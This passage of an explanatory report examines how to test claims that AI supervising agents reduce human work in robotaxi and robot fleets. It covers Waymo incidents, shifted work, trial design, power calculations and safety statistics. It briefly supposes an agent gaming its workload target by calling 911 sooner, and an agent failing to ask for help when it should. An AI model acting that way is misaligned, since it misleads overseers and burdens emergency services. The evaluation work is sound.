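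A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it requires the same staffing whether the machines need help once a day or every ten minutes. A limit on response time suits an agent-supported fleet better, because it remains meaningful however the company divides the work between software and people. California's regulator has asked whether it should set one for passengers who contact customer support. Waymo opposes the idea, arguing that staffing and response times may change as fleets grow, and would rather describe its expected times in its safety plan. Its argument is less persuasive because emergency dispatchers were left on hold during the blackout. Any limit would also have to apply during surges, since a quarterly average would hide long waits on a single evening.

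Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. California has taken a small step in that direction. In May 2026, at the request of the regulator's staff, Waymo added information about protecting riders during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026). San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. It also wants city agencies to be consulted on the drafts and able to request tabletop or on-road exercises. Such an exercise would be a good time to switch off the supervising agent and measure how fast the queue grows.

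## Testing whether the workload has really fallen

To claim a real reduction in workload, a company has to show that total human time and the strain on people have both fallen, for the same service and with no loss of safety. Switching off the agent during an exercise shows how much the control room depends on it, which may be a lot even if the agent saves hardly any work.

Total time includes that of everyone whose time the fleet uses, including reviewers, roadside crews and people the company doesn't employ. The same service means the same trips or deliveries in similar places, traffic and weather. If time falls while strain rises, the company has traded less time for more strain. If operators get more done in the same time, productivity has risen, which may be just as valuable, but their workload hasn't fallen.

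Counting requests can overstate how much the workload has fallen. Suppose operators answer ten requests of 30 seconds each, for a total of 300 seconds. With an agent, only four requests reach them, but these are harder and take 60 seconds each. The operators also spend six seconds reviewing each of the six cases the agent settled. The total is now 240 + 36 = 276 seconds, so the number of requests has fallen by 60%, but the time spent on them and on reviews has fallen by only 8%.

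### Other explanations for a fall

Even when total time does fall, the reason may be that the machines improved, not that the agent helped. In *Mulligan* (2026), robots practised tasks such as threading a nut while a person supervised every attempt and could take over. The share of time under human control generally fell from one round of training to the next as the robots learned. A company that had installed a supervising agent halfway through could easily have credited the agent with the drop. Recova's falling takeover rate is also hard to interpret, because its policies were retrained between rounds.

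The share of time that people control the robots also depends on how hard the robots' situations are. *Mulligan* compared two ways of choosing what the robots practised. That share was similar with both, although the resulting policies had different success rates in separate tests. *Mulligan* also tried dividing the share by the failure rate, but warns that this ratio partly reflects how long each takeover lasts.

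Routes can also change during a trial. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways in November 2026, and that Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide. In the same week, Waymo issued a recall, a software update to fix how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic. Anyone comparing operators' work before and after that week would have to allow for both the new routes and the new software.

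Requests per mile would be especially misleading, because without the faster freeway driving they would rise even if operators were exactly as busy.

The agent may also have stopped asking for help when it should have. In the rubbish-collecting test by Hasegawa and colleagues, operators were told not to step in unless a robot asked. Under that rule, a failure the system doesn't notice produces no request, so it looks the same in the count as a success. The researchers did not examine in detail how often the system missed a failure or asked for help it didn't need.

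To find cases where the agent should have called a person but didn't, auditors need to check a random sample of all machines, including those that never requested help. Suppose requests fall from 100 to 60 a day after the agent starts work. If the audit suggests that the agent should have called a person in another 15 cases a day, only 25 of the 40 avoided requests reduce the workload. The other 15 may come back later as longer cases or as jobs for a roadside crew.

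### Work that moves to other people

Robotaxi services already give other people work that a driver would have done. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a passenger who was still asleep in a Waymo nearly an hour after his six-minute ride had ended. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911, and firefighters opened the door.

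Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and city officials said that San Francisco had 250 in 2025. Austin dispatchers treat a call as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, but only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to the hospital. If four responders spend 15 minutes on each call, which is a guess, Austin's 99 calls took 99 responder hours. The company's log might show a few minutes of an assistant's time for each call.

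These figures don't prove that any supervising agent shifted work, because human assistants made the calls. The calls can also be justified, since a few passengers do need a hospital. But the figures show how a company could reduce its own workload without reducing the total. An agent with a target for keeping cases away from operators might call 911 sooner, which would improve the control room's workload figures.

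Police and firefighters also move stopped cars. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, who told the city's hearing in March that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it doesn't want this to become the default. The company also pointed to the 1,000 San Francisco responders it had helped train online. Better training should shorten each incident, but the hours responders spend training are also work the fleet creates.

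On a freeway in Redwood City, remote assistance failed to get a car past a roadside fire, and a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about half an hour after the call. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) counts at least six cases in which responders had to move cars, and says that Waymo declined to disclose how often its own roadside teams go out.

Some of the work goes to people who have no role in handling emergencies. The Los Angeles Times reports that robotaxi companies pay gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. Waymo also gives passengers some of the inspection work by prompting them to report their own spills. It charges a $50 cleaning fee, which rises to $100 if the next passenger finds the mess first.

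The same split can occur around a robot arm. In the system *HELP* (2026) describes, a teleoperator stays in one place and takes over robots through a headset, while a floor operator watches the robots on site, resets them and decides when some of them need the teleoperator. A study that counted only remote takeovers would leave out all of the floor operator's work.

Separate totals for roadside crews and rider support would still miss the work done by emergency services. A company would also need a total for that work, based on dispatchers' records. Outsiders can't yet calculate this total because robotaxi companies don't publish statistics on sleeping passengers or medical emergencies.

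### Replaying logged cases

The cheapest test of an agent is to give it old cases with the operators' answers removed and compare its choices with theirs. This replay shows whether the agent recognises common failures, how long it takes and how much its model calls cost, and a wrong answer can't hurt anyone. The test cases should come from later weeks than the cases engineers used to write the agent's instructions. Otherwise the agent may do well only on problems they prepared it for.

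Operators sometimes gave the wrong answer, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of the agent's accuracy. Experienced staff should judge the disagreements again without knowing which answer came from the agent. They should also check a sample of cases where the agent and operator agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

A recording shows only what followed the operator's decision. If the agent orders a detour where the operator told the robot to wait, nobody knows how the detour would have turned out unless a simulator can rerun the episode, as in the Chalmers study. Logs that start with a request for help also leave out the machines that should have asked but didn't. And because no operators take part in a test on recordings, such as FleetAgent's, it can't show that the agent saves anyone time.

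### Silent running beside the operators

In silent running, the agent receives live data from the working fleet and records what it would do, while operators work as usual without seeing its answers. This gives a realistic rate of false alerts, because trouble is as rare as in normal service. It also exposes problems that tests on recordings miss, such as slow connections, missing images and outages at the model's provider.

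The results put an upper limit on the time the agent could save by settling cases. Suppose operators spend 200 minutes of a shift on casework, and the agent would have correctly settled cases that took 60 of those minutes. Settling those cases would save at most 30% of casework time, whatever share of the cases they make up, and reviewing the agent's decisions will use up some of that saving. If the upper limit is too small to matter, the company can stop there.

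Silent running can't show how operators would react to the agent, such as whether they would trust a wrong suggestion or ignore a right one, because operators never see its suggestions. It also can't show whether the agent's remedies would have worked, because they are never carried out.

### Simulator studies with trained operators

Researchers can study those reactions by having operators work simulated shifts with and without the agent and measuring their strain and situation awareness. The simulations can include emergencies, wrong suggestions and a sudden loss of the agent without endangering anyone.

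Trained operators are important because unskilled people can make an agent look better than it is. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) had people watch a robot explore and step in when they thought it needed help, then simulated the results. The robot covered the most ground when experienced operators intervened. With some novices, it covered less ground than it would have alone. In one scenario, the robot did better alone than with anyone's help. An agent tested with novices might improve results merely by discouraging them from intervening.

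Participants usually try every version, so the order has to vary from person to person. Hasegawa's group used one fixed order and gave people 30 minutes of practice with full control but only ten with help on request. Both choices make the versions harder to compare.

Ratings may also depend on what people have just done. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants watched seven-second clips of moving drones, reported the colour of the one that disappeared, and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers expected each rating to depend partly on the size of the previous swarm, and designed their analysis around that. If they are right, ten drones will feel easier after 20 than after five, and a study that always increases fleet size in steps will get misleading ratings.

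An agent that helps with five machines may be little use with 15, so tests should vary the fleet size as well. *FleetScape* (2026) did this with a mixed-reality display on which pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones. Inspections per drone fell slightly from 5 to 10 drones and more sharply from 10 to 15. Pilots' ratings of their own awareness fell as their ratings of workload rose. The study tested a display, not a supervising agent, but the same design would work for an agent.

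A simulator study lasting a few hours can't reproduce months of quiet shifts, so it provides little evidence about boredom, fading skills or the habits people form after an agent has been right many times.

### A randomised trial in the working fleet

A randomised trial in a working fleet gives the best evidence that the agent caused a fall in workload. The company randomly assigns vehicles or shifts to three groups: no agent, a fixed set of rules, and the agent. The rules should have the same alerts and commands available as the agent, so that comparing those two groups shows what the language model adds.

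The group with rules matters because simple automation can reduce workload too. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people controlled a swarm through a helper robot. On a 21-point scale, they rated their workload at 11.87 when they drove the helper directly and at 9.66, or 19% lower, when they used ready-made movements and did not have to steer. If a trial compared the agent only with no agent, researchers would credit gains like that to the language model.

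Assigning individual vehicles to groups gives the company many units to compare, and all the groups face the same weather on the same day. But the same operators serve every group. If the agent frees some of their time, they will answer the other vehicles sooner too, which hides part of the agent's benefit. Operators also can't tell how much of a day's strain came from each group.

Assigning whole shifts makes strain easier to measure, because everyone on a shift works under the same conditions. But there are far fewer shifts than vehicles, so one group could get most of the quiet shifts by chance. The company can reduce this risk by matching similar shifts, such as three Friday evenings, and drawing lots to assign each one to a group.

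All groups need the same staffing and the same vehicle software throughout. The company should choose its main measure before the trial, so that it can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards. It should also count a shift in the agent's group even if the agent crashed halfway through, because dealing with these failures is part of the work of using an agent.

A trial of a few months can't show how the control room would cope with a blackout if none occurs during the trial, or how operators who have never worked without an agent will perform in five years.

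### How long the trial has to run

Suppose a fleet has 4 requests per 100 vehicle-hours and the agent might reduce them to 3. Requests arrive partly by chance, so a short trial could miss a real fall or find one that isn't there. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, called 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. If λ₀ and λ₁ are the request rates per vehicle-hour without and with the agent, each group needs about

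$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\lambda_0 + \lambda_1}{(\lambda_0 - \lambda_1)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.04 + 0.03}{0.01^2} \approx 5{,}500$$

vehicle-hours. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a comparison of two groups, 20 delivery robots working ten hours a day would take 55 days. A fleet with 1,600 cars on the road would reach the total in seven hours.

A seven-hour trial would be worthless, though, because requests cluster. One storm or broken traffic light can cause dozens of them, and some shifts are harder than others. If the company assigns whole shifts, the number it needs in each group is about

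$$m = 1 + 7.85 \times \frac{(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)/y \;+\; k^2(\lambda_0^2+\lambda_1^2)}{(\lambda_0-\lambda_1)^2}$$

Here y is the number of vehicle-hours in a shift, and k measures how much the underlying request rate varies between shifts, as a fraction of its average. With 800 vehicle-hours per shift and k = 0.25, each group needs 21 shifts, or about 17,000 vehicle-hours. A larger fleet would need fewer shifts, but still at least 14 in each group, because one bad evening affects all its cars.

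Measuring human time takes much longer than counting requests because a few long cases can change the total a great deal. The table's last row applies the example of ten 30-second requests to this fleet, so 4 requests per 100 vehicle-hours become 1.6 longer ones and 2.4 short reviews. It assumes that durations are exponentially distributed around their averages, as in the fan-out example.

| What the trial has to detect | Vehicle-hours in each group |
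|---|---|
| Requests fall from 4 to 1.6 per 100 vehicle-hours | 760 |
| Requests fall from 4 to 3 | 5,500 |
| Requests fall from 4 to 3, with shifts that vary by 25% | 17,000 |
| Requests fall from 4 to 3.5 | 23,500 |
| Human time falls by 8% while requests fall from 4 to 1.6 | 161,000 |

The first and last rows describe the same agent. A trial long enough to confirm that requests fell by 60% could still be 200 times too short to determine whether anyone had less work.

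### Checking that safety has not suffered

Serious accidents are so rare that a trial with none is weak evidence of safety. If accidents happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. After 3 million miles without an accident, a company can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one per million miles.

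That limit may be far above the rate before the trial. Suppose the fleet used to have one serious accident every 10 million miles, and the agent makes such accidents five times as common. The fleet would still have a 22% chance of completing 3 million miles without one.

Comparing two groups takes even more driving. If the normal rate is one accident per million miles, each group would need about 26 million miles for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, at the one-sided 5% level. Waymo's fleet drove over four million miles a week in February, so it could drive enough for both groups in about three months, but a small delivery fleet could not realistically drive that far.

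Most trials will therefore have to rely on warning signs that occur more often than serious accidents. These include wrong answers that a machine acted on, near misses soon after the agent or an operator gave advice, and stopped machines that got in the way of emergency crews. An increase in any of these is a reason to stop the trial, even if nobody has been hurt. Finding no increase is weaker evidence, because nobody knows exactly how closely these signs track serious accidents.

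### The closest published studies

No public field trial of a supervising agent appears to meet these conditions. The closest operator study is Chen, Zhu and colleagues' *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (2026). Their system plans work for robots dealing with fires, leaks and injured people at a simulated chemical plant. A language model suggests the steps, formal rules keep the tasks in a permitted order, and an operator confirms or changes the plan.

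Eighteen volunteers took part, three of whom had relevant expertise. The average number of interactions fell by 77%, from 3.49 when planning by hand to 0.79 with the system. Ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire fell by 49%. The abstract calls this a fall in "physiological stress", but the questionnaire measures how demanding people found the work. The paper also reports smaller falls of 11.5% in cognitive workload and 11.2% in psychological stress, which it links to heart-rate and skin measurements.

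The results suggest that the system made planning easier, but not that it would reduce the work of supervising a fleet. It was compared with planning everything by hand, which is an easy baseline to beat, and fixed rules might have achieved much of the gain. Participants also improved with practice, and their success rate with the system rose from 59.4% to 87.6% as they trained. In a larger simulation with 40 robots, one operator still made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their system assumes the robots can reliably carry out each planned action, whereas a supervising agent is needed mostly when they can't.

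The drone experiment by Barr and colleagues used conventional machine learning, but its design is better in one respect, because half the participants started with the advice and half without it. With the advice, participants found 20% more targets and searched 26% more of the area. Their average workload score was 57.5 with the advice and 58.9 without it, which was not a significant difference.

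Barr's group took the similar scores as support for its prediction that the advice would not add to mental load. But a small study can miss a real increase, so researchers who want to show that strain hasn't risen should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter and test whether they can rule it out. Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the advice and 6.8 without it, but they only supervised six.

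Few studies examine how strain changes as the fleet grows. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which people approve a language model's plans, check them or answer robots' requests for help. None of these systems' developers had measured how these kinds of intervention affect cognitive load as the team grows. The survey concludes that such measurements are essential for finding out whether one operator can oversee more than a handful of robots. *FleetScape*'s tests with three fleet sizes show that researchers can make such measurements.

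### A checklist for reading a claim

These questions help to judge a company's or researcher's claim that an agent has reduced human work:

1. **What fell?** Look for total human time and strain. If the claim gives only requests or interventions, find out what counts as one and how long the remaining ones take.
2. **What was the comparison?** Doing everything by hand is the easiest baseline to beat. Fixed rules with the same commands are a fairer one.
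3. **Whose time is in the total?** It should include reviewers, engineers who maintain the agent, roadside crews, cleaners and emergency services.
4. **Did anything else change?** Check the routes, weather, software versions, staffing and number of completed trips.
5. **Did anyone look for missed calls?** An audit should include machines that never asked for help.
6. **Where did the test take place?** Results from recordings, simulators and laboratories can't establish a saving in a working fleet.
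7. **Who were the operators?** Check how many took part, whether they had training, and whether the order of conditions varied.
8. **Did the strain ratings come from people?** *Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes using simulated agents to forecast NASA-TLX scores before anyone does a task. Its goal is not to replace user studies, and a forecast can't show that real operators felt less strain.
9. **Which ratings did the researchers use?** The seven-person drone study in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* used only mental demand, effort and frustration, so it couldn't show whether people felt more rushed.
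10. **How uncertain is the result?** Look for a range as well as an average, and check that the calculation allows for clusters of requests.
11. **How many miles or hours support the safety claim?** "No accidents" means little without that number.
12. **Do the results include the agent's bad days?** Leaving out crashes, outages and surges makes the saving look larger than it is.
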